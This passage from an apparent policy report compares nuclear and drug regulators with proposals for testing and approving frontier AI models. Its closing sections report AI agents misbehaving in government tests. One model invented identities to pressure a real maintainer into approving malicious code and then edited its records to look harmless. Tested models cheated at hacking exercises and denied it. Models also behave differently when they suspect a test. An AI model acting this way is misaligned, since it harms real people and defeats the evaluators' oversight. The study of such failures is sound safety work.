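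In 2023 the French government, which was planning a new series of reactors, proposed to merge the two bodies. It argued that this would pool scarce skills and speed up decisions. Unions and other opponents feared that managers who wanted a particular decision would pressure the experts, and that the public would no longer see when the experts and the regulator disagreed. Parliament rejected the plan that year but passed a new version in 2024. The merged body, the Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR), began work in January 2025.

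The law requires ASNR to separate the staff responsible for an expert assessment from those who prepare the decision. This keeps some of the old division, although both groups now work for the same organisation. There is little evidence yet on how well this works, because ASNR is less than two years old and serious accidents are so rare that a change in safety could take decades to detect. A quicker check would be to see whether its decisions still sometimes differ from its published assessments.

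The Japanese case is a reason for an AI agency not to buy in all its expertise. It needs enough scientists of its own to notice when a laboratory's result is weak or answers the wrong question. The French case is harder to learn from because the old arrangement had not failed as Japan's had. Its critics mainly said it was slow and divided scarce experts between two bodies.

### Executive Order 14300

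On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to license reactors faster. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), he blamed the agency for trying to remove even remote risks without considering the harm of having less nuclear power. He called for staff cuts, fixed deadlines and limits on hourly fees, and told the NRC to consider economic and national security benefits alongside safety.

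Congress had already told the NRC in 2024 not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. But the order also took a position on a scientific question, telling the NRC to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation does harm in proportion to its size. It stated that models built on this assumption "lack sound scientific basis". A president can legitimately choose to accept more risk, but that choice does not show that the risk is smaller. The effect of very low doses was Weinberg's example of a question that experiments can hardly settle.

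The order also directed the NRC to rely on earlier reviews of reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had tested, and to look only at risks from their new uses. Bowen and colleagues recount that an administration official reportedly told the NRC to "rubber stamp" designs the Energy Department had already approved. The NRC's chair at the time confirmed the remark to Congress and said the agency would not do so. The NRC finalised the resulting rule in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026), applicants can submit the earlier test data but must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

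The order required cutting the advisory committee to the minimum staff and functions set by law and limiting its reviews to "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. On 17 November 2026, the NRC published a rule to do this. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that welcomes the change, reports that the rule ends the committee's automatic review of licence renewals, of which 85 are coming up. The committee would also need the commissioners' approval to start general safety studies. As of early December, the rule was open for public comment until 17 December. It takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

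The NRC estimates that ending the automatic reviews would save 87.5 hours per renewal, or about 7,400 hours across all 85 renewals. Ending the committee's regular reviews of the NRC's safety research would save an estimated 73,100 hours, nearly ten times as much. Most of the estimated saving in hours would therefore come from less scrutiny of the agency's own research.

The rule also excludes emergency planning outside the plant from the committee's remit. In 1966 the committee warned that emergency planning was receiving too little attention, and the warning eventually led to minimum requirements for nuclear plants. Under the new rule, the committee could not raise concerns about planning outside the plant on its own initiative.

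The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change. He said in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) that the rule reflected the committee's mission of giving expert advice on new reactor technologies. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, has complained that the committee's reviews often repeat the staff's work. Bowen and colleagues, one of whom once chaired the NRC, agree that some reviews add little, including those of designs that the NRC has already approved. They suggest that the NRC reconsider requiring committee reviews for licence renewals.

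They disagree about who should choose what to skip. Bowen and colleagues want the committee itself to decide, because the commissioners have a narrower range of technical knowledge and would probably rely on staff who may not want their work examined. They also worry about pressure from the White House, which had already dismissed one commissioner. An adviser that needs the agency's permission to examine a problem is of little use for catching problems the agency overlooks.

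The law still requires the committee to review new power reactors, but Congress could limit those reviews further. In July, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors* (Patteson, 2026) reported on a bill that would do so and on Democrats' objections to it. The committee is not closing, and the NRC was still inviting applications for membership in May 2026. The agency has also finalised faster procedures for contested hearings and proposed a 553-page rewrite of its licensing rules (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). *Maintaining the Credibility and Independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* views the reforms more favourably and credits the NRC with moving quickly while trying to preserve its independence and technical rigour.

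### Inspection across borders

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides work in a similar way to check that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors visit sites, compare records with the material they find, and wipe surfaces with cloths to collect tiny particles. Laboratories run by the IAEA and by member countries analyse these samples, which carry codes instead of place names so that the analysts don't know which country they came from. IAEA staff in Vienna interpret the results, and the 35-country Board of Governors judges whether a state has broken its obligations.

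Iran's case shows that a measurement can support a country's explanation without settling whether it broke the rules. In 2003, samples from Iranian sites contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said they had arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad. In 2005 the IAEA compared them with parts from Pakistan and found that most of the particles probably did come from abroad. That September the IAEA's Board still found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, because it had hidden nuclear work for years. The vote was 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions.

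The Board can report a country to the UN Security Council, but it cannot close a facility. Its members are governments with alliances and interests, so scientific agreement does not guarantee that they will act. An international AI body could adopt the practice of coding samples and have several laboratories repeat important tests. It would still depend on countries to let its inspectors in, and a developer would have to trust every laboratory that received its model.

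### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear regulators work with well-understood physics. Engineers can calculate how a chain reaction behaves and check the results against experiments, though the odds of a rare accident remain uncertain. AI testers have no comparable theory. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that small changes in the wording of a test can significantly change a model's score, and that nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm.

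The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that cannot answer difficult questions about biology is probably unable to help someone make a biological weapon, but a model that answers them well may also be unable to. He suggests first working out what evidence would convince a sceptical official, such as a controlled trial with non-experts, and then designing practical tests that come close to it. Other researchers want developers to supply positive evidence that a model is safe, as Kairos had to for its reactor. Reactor designers can use accepted methods to make that case, but AI developers would have to invent many of theirs.

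Nuclear regulators also have far fewer designs to review than an AI agency would, and more time. The NRC has issued combined construction and operating licences for only eight projects since 2000. It opened a docket for new advanced-reactor rules in 2019, the rules took effect in April 2026, and by November nobody had applied under them. If an AI agency took seven years to write a rule, the models it was written for would probably no longer be in use. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction may also need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI.

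A reactor also stays in one place, and the NRC can order it to shut down. But a developer can change an AI model after release by giving it new tools or training it further, and no agency can recall every copy once people have downloaded the model. Resident inspectors at a developer's offices might still be useful because they could see changes between formal tests, but they wouldn't help with copies running elsewhere.

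AI oversight today has more in common with reactor licensing in 1956 than with the NRC's review of a familiar water-cooled plant. In 1956 reactors were new, the regulator had little experience, and its advisers often had to say they didn't know. Congressional staff considered whether public expert reviews might be a temporary measure for that experimental period. Once regulators know a reactor design well, they can reasonably let the advisers skip reviewing it. That is harder with AI, because two models built nearly the same way can have different capabilities, and an agency may need to test a model before it can tell whether the model is novel enough to need expert review.

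## How medicines regulators divide testing, advice and approval

Engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour before it is built, but nobody can tell from a molecule's structure whether it will help patients, so someone has to give the drug to people and compare the results. In the United States, the European Union and Britain, the company that wants to sell the drug runs and pays for these trials. The regulator says what evidence it will accept, checks the company's results and can refuse the drug. Because the company has so much to gain from a good result, many of the regulator's procedures are meant to restrict how the company runs and reports the trials.

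### A drug's path through the FDA

Before a company first tests a new drug in people, it submits its laboratory and animal results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), along with a plan for the trial. The FDA can block the trial. Early trials involve a few dozen people, and later ones hundreds or thousands.

Before the large trials, the company usually meets FDA staff to discuss what the trials will measure. It can ask for a written agreement on the number of patients, the statistical analysis and the main outcome, known as the endpoint. The FDA can later abandon the agreement only if an important scientific problem emerges. This makes it harder for the company to choose a flattering measure after seeing the data, and for the FDA to demand a different measure from the one agreed.

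When the trials end, the company submits the records of individual patients along with its own conclusions. FDA statisticians rerun the company's analysis and try others, such as one that assumes patients who dropped out did badly. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals that ran the trials and compare the submitted data with patients' files. Other inspectors check the factory.

The FDA may then ask an advisory committee for its opinion. It has about 30 such committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, the investigative office of Congress. Members serve for up to four years, and the FDA can add temporary members with special knowledge for a single meeting. The company and the FDA's staff each present their analysis in public, outsiders can speak, and the members usually vote on questions that the FDA has written. The FDA then makes the final decision, and either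 approves the drug for stated uses or sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why it will not.

Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including any cases. Companies therefore have to report serious reactions after a drug goes on sale, and the FDA searches health records for patterns. The FDA can then require new studies, add warnings or withdraw its approval.

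The hardest disputes are often about the endpoint, the outcome a trial measures. AstraZeneca tested its drug camizestrant in breast cancer patients whose blood showed a mutation that makes standard treatment less effective. Patients joined the comparison as soon as the mutation appeared, before scans showed the cancer growing. Those who switched to camizestrant went longer before their cancer grew. But BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* reported that financial analysts doubted an early switch helped patients in the long run, since it might only bring forward a benefit they could have had later. On 30 April 2026 the FDA's cancer committee voted 6 to 3 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks. Targeted Oncology's *FDA's ODAC Votes Against Camizestrant in Advanced Breast Cancer* (2026) reported that the committee cited the trial's design and the lack of data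 on whether patients lived longer. The FDA (2026) still approved the drug in September, using accelerated approval, which lets it accept an early sign of benefit and normally requires the company to confirm the benefit later.

The FDA also changes its general standard of evidence. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one main trial would be enough for approval, instead of the two the agency had historically relied on, according to AJMC, a medical journal's news service. The leaders argued that scientists now understand biology better and have other ways to confirm that a drug works.

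### How often the FDA departs from its committees

Two large studies appear to conflict on whether the FDA is stricter than its advisers. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 voting meetings on all kinds of medical products between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases, and was stricter in three-quarters of those. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings on prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021. The FDA departed from 12% of the 298 votes that the researchers could compare with its actions, mostly by approving a drug that the committee had opposed.

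Much of the contradiction seems to come from how long the researchers waited before comparing the vote with the outcome.

| Votes | When the researchers compared them | Departures | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: 376, all medical products | Within a year | 22% | FDA stricter in 75% |
| Daval and colleagues: 215, new drugs | After one year | 14% | FDA stricter in 22 of 30 |
| Daval and colleagues: 207, new drugs | In November 2022 | 12% | FDA more lenient in 20 of 25 |

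A year after the vote, the FDA had not approved 22 of the new drugs that its committees supported, and it had approved 8 that they opposed. By November 2022, only 5 of the supported drugs were still unapproved, and the FDA had approved 20 of the opposed drugs. The last row leaves out eight early votes that a later vote replaced.

For drugs already on sale, the number of disagreements counted also depends on how long the FDA is given to act. Zhang told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that the FDA did not follow its committees' advice after 13 of 27 meetings about safety measures such as new warnings. In 12 of those 13 cases, it had not acted within a year. Daval and colleagues allowed more time and looked only at drugs, and found that the FDA had declined the recommended action in 3 of 26 cases.

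When the FDA approves a drug long after its advisers voted against it, it may be responding to new evidence rather than overruling them. Among the drugs it approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one, which is long enough for new evidence to arrive. But the FDA rarely asked its advisers about that evidence. It eventually approved 26 new drugs that a committee had opposed, and a committee had met again and changed its recommendation for only six of them. The FDA clearly disagreed with its advisers on two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib. The advisers voted to wait for trial results, and the FDA approved both drugs before the results came in.

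An agreement rate of 88% doesn't measure how much influence the committees have. Daval and colleagues note that the advisers may persuade the FDA or may simply predict its decision. The FDA might also arrange a committee to favour the decision it wants, since it writes the questions and picks the temporary members. Those members made up half the voters at 88 meetings studied in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. The FDA's decisions matched the temporary members' view in 87.5% of cases and the permanent members' view in 80.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

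The rate also leaves out every drug that the FDA never sent to a committee. Committee meetings on drugs fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. The FDA consulted a committee on 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010 and only 6% in 2021, according to an earlier study cited in *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen. An AI agency could likewise keep a promise to follow its advisory commission nine times out of ten by consulting the commission only when the two were likely to agree.

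### Aducanumab

The FDA most famously went against its advisers over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The drug removes amyloid plaque, a protein deposit that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two identical large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested that they would fail. It then analysed more of the trial data. In one trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than patients on a placebo, but in the other the drug had not helped.

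FDA officials who favoured the drug wrote a joint briefing document with Biogen for the advisory committee, but an FDA statistician disagreed with it. In November 2020 the committee considered whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, given everything else that was known. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

In June 2021 the FDA granted the drug accelerated approval because it removed plaque, which the agency judged reasonably likely to help patients. The FDA had never asked the committee about this argument, and an official had told members at the meeting that the agency was not using plaque as a stand-in for clinical benefit. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. A congressional investigation in 2022 criticised the FDA's unusually close work with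 Biogen.

The FDA made its approval conditional on a further trial to confirm the benefit. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, largely refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and few patients took it. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial. Abrams attributes the withdrawal to concerns about safety and effectiveness. Biogen said that neither concern played a part and that it was moving resources to other Alzheimer's treatments.

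The FDA's reasoning about plaque may have been right. Two later drugs that remove it, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed patients' decline in large trials. But the agency changed the question after its advisers had answered, so their vote did not address the argument it finally relied on. A duty to give reasons would not have prevented this, because the FDA did publish its reasons. To prevent it, the agency would have had to take the new argument back to the committee before deciding.

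### Fewer meetings in 2025 and 2026

The FDA used its advisory committees much less after the Trump administration took office in January 2025. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the agency held 14 meetings that year, down from 38 in 2024. The investment bank Jefferies counted only seven that concerned decisions on particular products. The FDA went against the committee's vote in three of those seven cases (43%), compared with 16% in 2020–2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two drugs that the advisers opposed and rejected one that they supported. With only seven votes, one different decision would have changed the rate by 14 percentage points, so the fall in meetings is much better evidence of a change than the rise in disagreement.

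George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said in September 2025 that he wanted to stop holding expert committee meetings on individual drugs. In KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, he argued that the meetings took a great deal of work and were redundant because the FDA was now publishing its rejection letters. He wanted to use committees for broader questions instead, such as which endpoint suits a particular disease. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that meetings let outsiders comment before a decision, whereas letters explain it afterwards. Publishing rejection letters also wouldn't have helped with aducanumab, because the FDA approved it.

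Critics of committee meetings are right that they can be expensive. Sydnexis, which was developing a treatment for short-sightedness, told Lawrence that it had spent millions preparing for a meeting that the FDA requested in July 2025 and cancelled in August. The FDA rejected the drug in October. Some FDA staff had also felt for years that certain meetings served mainly as political cover. But the "expert panels" that the FDA began holding on subjects that interested its leaders lacked the safeguards of committee meetings. According to Abrams, the public could not testify at the panel on hormone treatment for menopause, and nobody recorded the panellists' conflicts of interest. RAPS reported that Daval and Kesselheim have questioned whether such panels are lawful.

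The camizestrant meeting in April 2026 was the first on a drug application in nine months. In June a committee unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had earlier declined to review (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July another committee narrowly supported wider use of four peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. There was little evidence that the peptides were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). The committee's members included people who promoted peptides (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). Kennedy had replaced all the members of a separate vaccine committee in 2025.

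On 30 September 2026 the FDA (2026) called its committees "a cornerstone" of its work and began a national search for new members. It is unclear whether this support will last. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the acting commissioner who announced the search is leaving and that Kennedy has named another temporary head.

American nuclear law requires an advisory committee to review every new power reactor, so the NRC can't skip this step. The FDA has more freedom. For a drug with a new active ingredient, by law it must either consult a committee or explain in its approval letter why it didn't. The explanation is often a stock sentence saying that the application raised no significant issues. A stronger rule for an AI agency would list the cases that must go to the advisory commission, such as when a model's developer and testers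 disagree about whether its safeguards work.

### The European Union's opinion and decision

In the European Union, one institution gives the scientific opinion and another makes the decision. A company that wants to sell a drug throughout the EU applies to the European Medicines Agency. The agency's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, most of whose members come from national regulators, assesses the evidence, with teams from two countries leading the assessment. The committee recommends approval or refusal, and the European Commission makes the legally binding decision. The Commission almost always follows the committee's opinion, and has to explain why in detail if it wants to depart from it.

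The medicines committee weighs a drug's benefits against its risks and says whether patients should have it, whereas EFSA, the EU's food safety adviser, only assesses risks. The committee therefore makes much of the value judgment before the Commission sees the file. National governments decide on price and public funding.

The Commission can still question an opinion. In November 2024 the committee supported lecanemab for a limited group of Alzheimer's patients. The Commission asked it to consider newer safety information and whether the planned precautions were clear enough. The committee kept its opinion, and the Commission approved the drug in April 2025. An AI agency could likewise send advice back with written questions and receive a written reply before rejecting it.

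European regulators have traditionally relied more than the FDA on companies' own analyses of their trials. The European Medicines Agency began a pilot in 2022 to find out how much it would gain from analysing the patient-level data itself. The EU separates advice from decisions more clearly than the United States does, but its advisers have worked less directly with the trial data.

Europe also has public laboratories, called official medicines control laboratories, which test samples of medicines. For vaccines and products made from blood, they can test each batch before the company sells it. They check whether the product contains the right ingredients at the right strength and is free of contamination. They do not repeat the clinical trials or judge whether the drug works. A laboratory that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities has a much wider job, closer to running part of the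 clinical trial.

### Britain's three bodies

Britain's system comes closest to dividing the work between a testing laboratory, an advisory commission and a deciding agency. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) licenses medicines on behalf of ministers. The Commission on Human Medicines, a group of independent experts, advises on whether medicines are safe, effective and of good quality. The National Institute for Biological Standards and Control tests biological products such as vaccines and prepares the reference samples that laboratories around the world use to check that their measurements agree.

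The laboratory, the commission and the MHRA all took part when Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020. The companies had run the trials, and MHRA staff examined the results as they came in. The laboratory tested batches before doctors could use them. Its tests could show that a batch was sound, but not whether the vaccine's benefits justified its risks. The commission considered that question and advised that the vaccine met the required standards, and the MHRA authorised it for the government.

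The commission also protects companies. Before the MHRA refuses a licence because of doubts about a medicine's safety, quality or effectiveness, it must normally consult the commission, and the company can put its case. A developer facing a ban on an AI model would gain from a similar hearing. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic had no independent body to hear its case.

The three bodies have separate jobs but are not fully independent of one another. The laboratory has been part of the MHRA since 2013, and MHRA staff support the commission's work. The commission normally meets in private and publishes summaries, while FDA committees debate in public. This arrangement helps the bodies share information quickly, as they did in 2020, but outsiders have to trust that the agency does not pressure its own laboratory or decide what its advisers see.

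The reference samples may be the most useful part of the British system for AI. Two laboratories that measure a vaccine's strength can test the same standard sample and correct for differences between their methods. AI testers could keep a few older models for the same purpose. If two laboratories score one of these models very differently, their methods are probably at fault, and they can look for the problem before anyone relies on their results for a new model.

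### Industry fees

Until 1992 American taxpayers paid for the FDA's drug reviews, which were often slow. Congress then let the agency charge companies so that it could hire more reviewers, and the FDA agreed to target dates for its decisions. In the 2025 financial year, a company paid about $4.3 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data. Fees now cover well over half the cost of the FDA's drug review programme and about nine-tenths of the European Medicines Agency's budget.

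A drug company pays the FDA's review fee whether or not the agency approves its drug, so an individual fee does not buy approval. Critics worry more about the agency's dependence on the industry as a whole. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA has negotiated performance goals with the companies that pay them. Supporters reply that faster reviews also benefit patients, and that Congress could fund enough reviewers itself but has chosen not to.

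The best-known evidence of harm concerns the deadlines that came with the fees. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two medical researchers found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. Hard cases may also take reviewers longer and carry more risk, so the deadline itself may not have caused the problems. The finding is a reason to be careful with deadlines, but it does not show that fees make reviewers lenient.

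For AI, Stein and colleagues suggest funding public testers and outside auditors from a mixture of taxes and industry fees. Dependence on industry fees could be a greater problem than it is in medicines regulation, because a handful of developers would pay most of the money. If one of them moved abroad or delayed its next model, the agency could lose a large part of its income. A yearly levy on all large developers, paid into a common fund, would be safer than a charge for each review.

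### A defined product, an agreed endpoint and a veto

Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined whether this system could work for frontier models in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define "approval regulation" as a system in which a product needs a government licence that depends on experiments meeting a minimum standard. They conclude that a simple copy would fit AI badly, although better tests and experience with other rules could improve the fit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, was more hopeful in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommended requiring developers to prove that their models are safe enough and letting regulators examine the evidence themselves throughout a model's life. Merlin Stein co-wrote that report and led the comparison of nine industries, so their similar conclusions should not count as independent support.

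Approval depends on the product staying the same after testing. A drug has a fixed active ingredient, dose, manufacturing process and list of approved uses, and the company needs permission to make important changes. An AI developer may change a model's safeguards, tools and instructions many times a year, and other companies build the model into their own products. Anthropic sold essentially the same model under two names, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with different safeguards and to different customers. An AI regulator would therefore have to approve a combination of model, safeguards and permitted users.

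The FDA has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that favours seriously considering approval regulation for frontier models. Each device has a stated medical purpose, such as finding signs of disease in a scan, so the FDA knows what to test. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes in advance, so the company needs no new permission for updates within the plan. An AI agency could use such plans for routine updates to a frontier model and require new tests when the developer adds abilities the plan doesn't cover.

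A general-purpose model has no list of approved uses. Doctors can prescribe a drug for conditions it isn't approved for, but they have training and a professional duty to the patient. Almost all chatbot use resembles this unapproved use of drugs, except that no doctor is involved.

AI testing also lacks an agreed endpoint. Cancer researchers can disagree about whether slower tumour growth is good enough, but they agree that longer survival would be. AI testers measure things like success at breaking into a simulated network, and nobody knows how closely that score tracks the number or severity of real attacks. The score is a stand-in for the harm, much as plaque was for Alzheimer's disease. Testers also cannot enrol a hacking model's likely victims in a trial. Carpenter and Ezell add that some AI harms are too poorly understood for anyone to give them a meaningful probability, a problem that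 more data from the existing tests would not solve.

The benefits are even harder to define. The FDA asks whether a drug helps people with a particular disease enough to justify its risks to them. A frontier model may help a programmer, a student and a criminal, so the deciding agency would have to compare some people's gains with other people's losses.

The veto is the easiest of the three to create, because a legislature can do it by passing a law. It also gives the regulator much of its power to demand evidence. Drug companies accept the FDA's trial designs and hand over patients' records because they cannot sell the drug otherwise. When AI testing is voluntary, a developer has less reason to repeat a test that went badly or to provide data that might count against it.

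But a veto on sales may come too late for AI. Unlike a drug in a warehouse, a model can do harm before the developer has any customers, because it can be stolen or can act outside a test. The FDA's power over the first human trial may therefore be a better guide than its power over sales. An AI agency could require developers to get permission before giving a very capable model access to the internet or using it widely among their own staff.

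An agency could adopt some of the FDA's procedures before anyone solves the problems of the product and the endpoint. It could agree on the tests with the developer in advance and require the full record of every attempt instead of a summary score. Its own staff could then rerun the analysis and inspect how the developer carried out the tests. *Certified Safe* also lists measures that governments should pursue before they apply approval regulation to frontier models.

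Drug trials expand in stages, and AI developers already do something similar when they release a model to a few partners first. Staged release works well for finding faults that any user might meet, but it is much less effective against misuse, because the trusted partners who try the model first are the least likely to misuse it.

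## Government laboratories that test AI models

Unlike drug companies, developers of frontier models have let government laboratories test their products mostly by choice. Britain set up its laboratory in November 2023 and the United States announced one the same month, but neither laboratory can stop a model's release.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). No British law requires developers to give it their models. The government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud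 and child sexual abuse.

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to computing. It calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. Several of its leaders used to work for AI developers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, once led OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister on AI. Her two roles help the institute's findings reach the prime minister quickly, but they also mean that the same person helps run the measurements and advises on how to respond to them.

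Developers can give the institute much more than customers get. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations it did not sell, and internal security information. The researchers also worked with early safeguards and data from the classifiers while trying to get around those protections.

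The institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Much of this work covers hacking, chemistry and biology, but the institute also tests behaviour. One of its 2026 benchmarks checks whether a system discloses that it is an AI when a user asks, in five languages and in both text and speech. In July the institute tested whether five leading models would break the rules of its hacking exercises. All five did, and most did not admit it when questioned, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

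### Who receives the results

The developer gets the institute's findings while it can still change the model. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, described the institute's job as measuring capabilities and recommending "risk mitigations". These recommendations go to the developer. The institute's public trends report was "not intended to make policy recommendations", according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Inside government, the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists work closely with the institute, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

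The trends report found that the institute's attackers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. They could still bypass every system they tested. The 40-fold figure depends on the skill of one team. That team may have improved between the tests, and if so, the figure understates how much the safeguards improved.

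The public learns of some results only through the developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes the models and their tests, has four sections on the British institute's work, covering hacking ability, the strength of the safeguards, the model's behaviour, and how easily a monitor could follow what the model was doing. Anthropic wrote the document, so it made the final decision on how to present those results. The institute's own reports are a partial check on this. The institute also publishes some of its testing software, which lets other researchers look for flaws in its methods.

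The institute was unusually open about its worst failure, a cyber evaluation in which AI agents acted against real people. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that an agent running on Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, invented online identities, and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

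The institute counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and the other six models together did so in 1 of 79 (about 1%).

The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, and some of its prompts were misconfigured. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stokel-Walker that describing the agents as "going rogue" could obscure these human decisions. But in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have finished the task as intended. The institute had not built real-time monitoring for these tests, so it was general network monitoring that caught the activity. A public laboratory can make the same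 kind of mistake as a developer, so somebody outside it needs to check its safety too.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". In December 2026 the British institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study of how easy frontier models are to oversee. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

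Anthropic tried to measure how often Mythos 5.2 acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than only considering it. It used tools that read the model's internal activity to find the share of tests in which this awareness appeared to affect a concrete choice. The share was 43%, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, as cheema (2026) pointed out in a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The post's main complaint was that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

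How much a clean result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous depends on that missing number. In the invented example from earlier, 10% of models are dangerous, and the test catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Suppose that the danger lies in how the model behaves, that the test is a single run, and that a dangerous model suspects it is being tested 96% of the time. If it hides its bad behaviour in a share h of those cases, the test catches 0.8 × (1 − 0.96 × h) of dangerous models.

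| Share of suspected tests in which a dangerous model hides (h) | Dangerous models caught | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 6.7% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 9.9% |

In the last row, the pass barely changes the agency's estimate of the chance of danger, which was 10% before the test. An agency with a 5% threshold would release the model in the first row and delay it in the second, although the laboratory would report the same pass in both. The agency cannot tell from the 96% figure alone which row is right.

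When a model may suspect that it is being tested, a bad result is more informative than a good one. A model cannot break into a simulated network without the ability to do so, so success on a capability test is evidence of that ability whatever the model believed. When a test shows harmful behaviour, a developer might object that the model attacked people only because it thought they were simulated. The institute examined this objection in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), using simulated copies of the test that had gone wrong. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The institute advised evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when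 the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

The case also shows that awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer, since this model behaved worse while believing that nothing was real. Newer models have done better in similar tests. Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5, though it warned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models noticing the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

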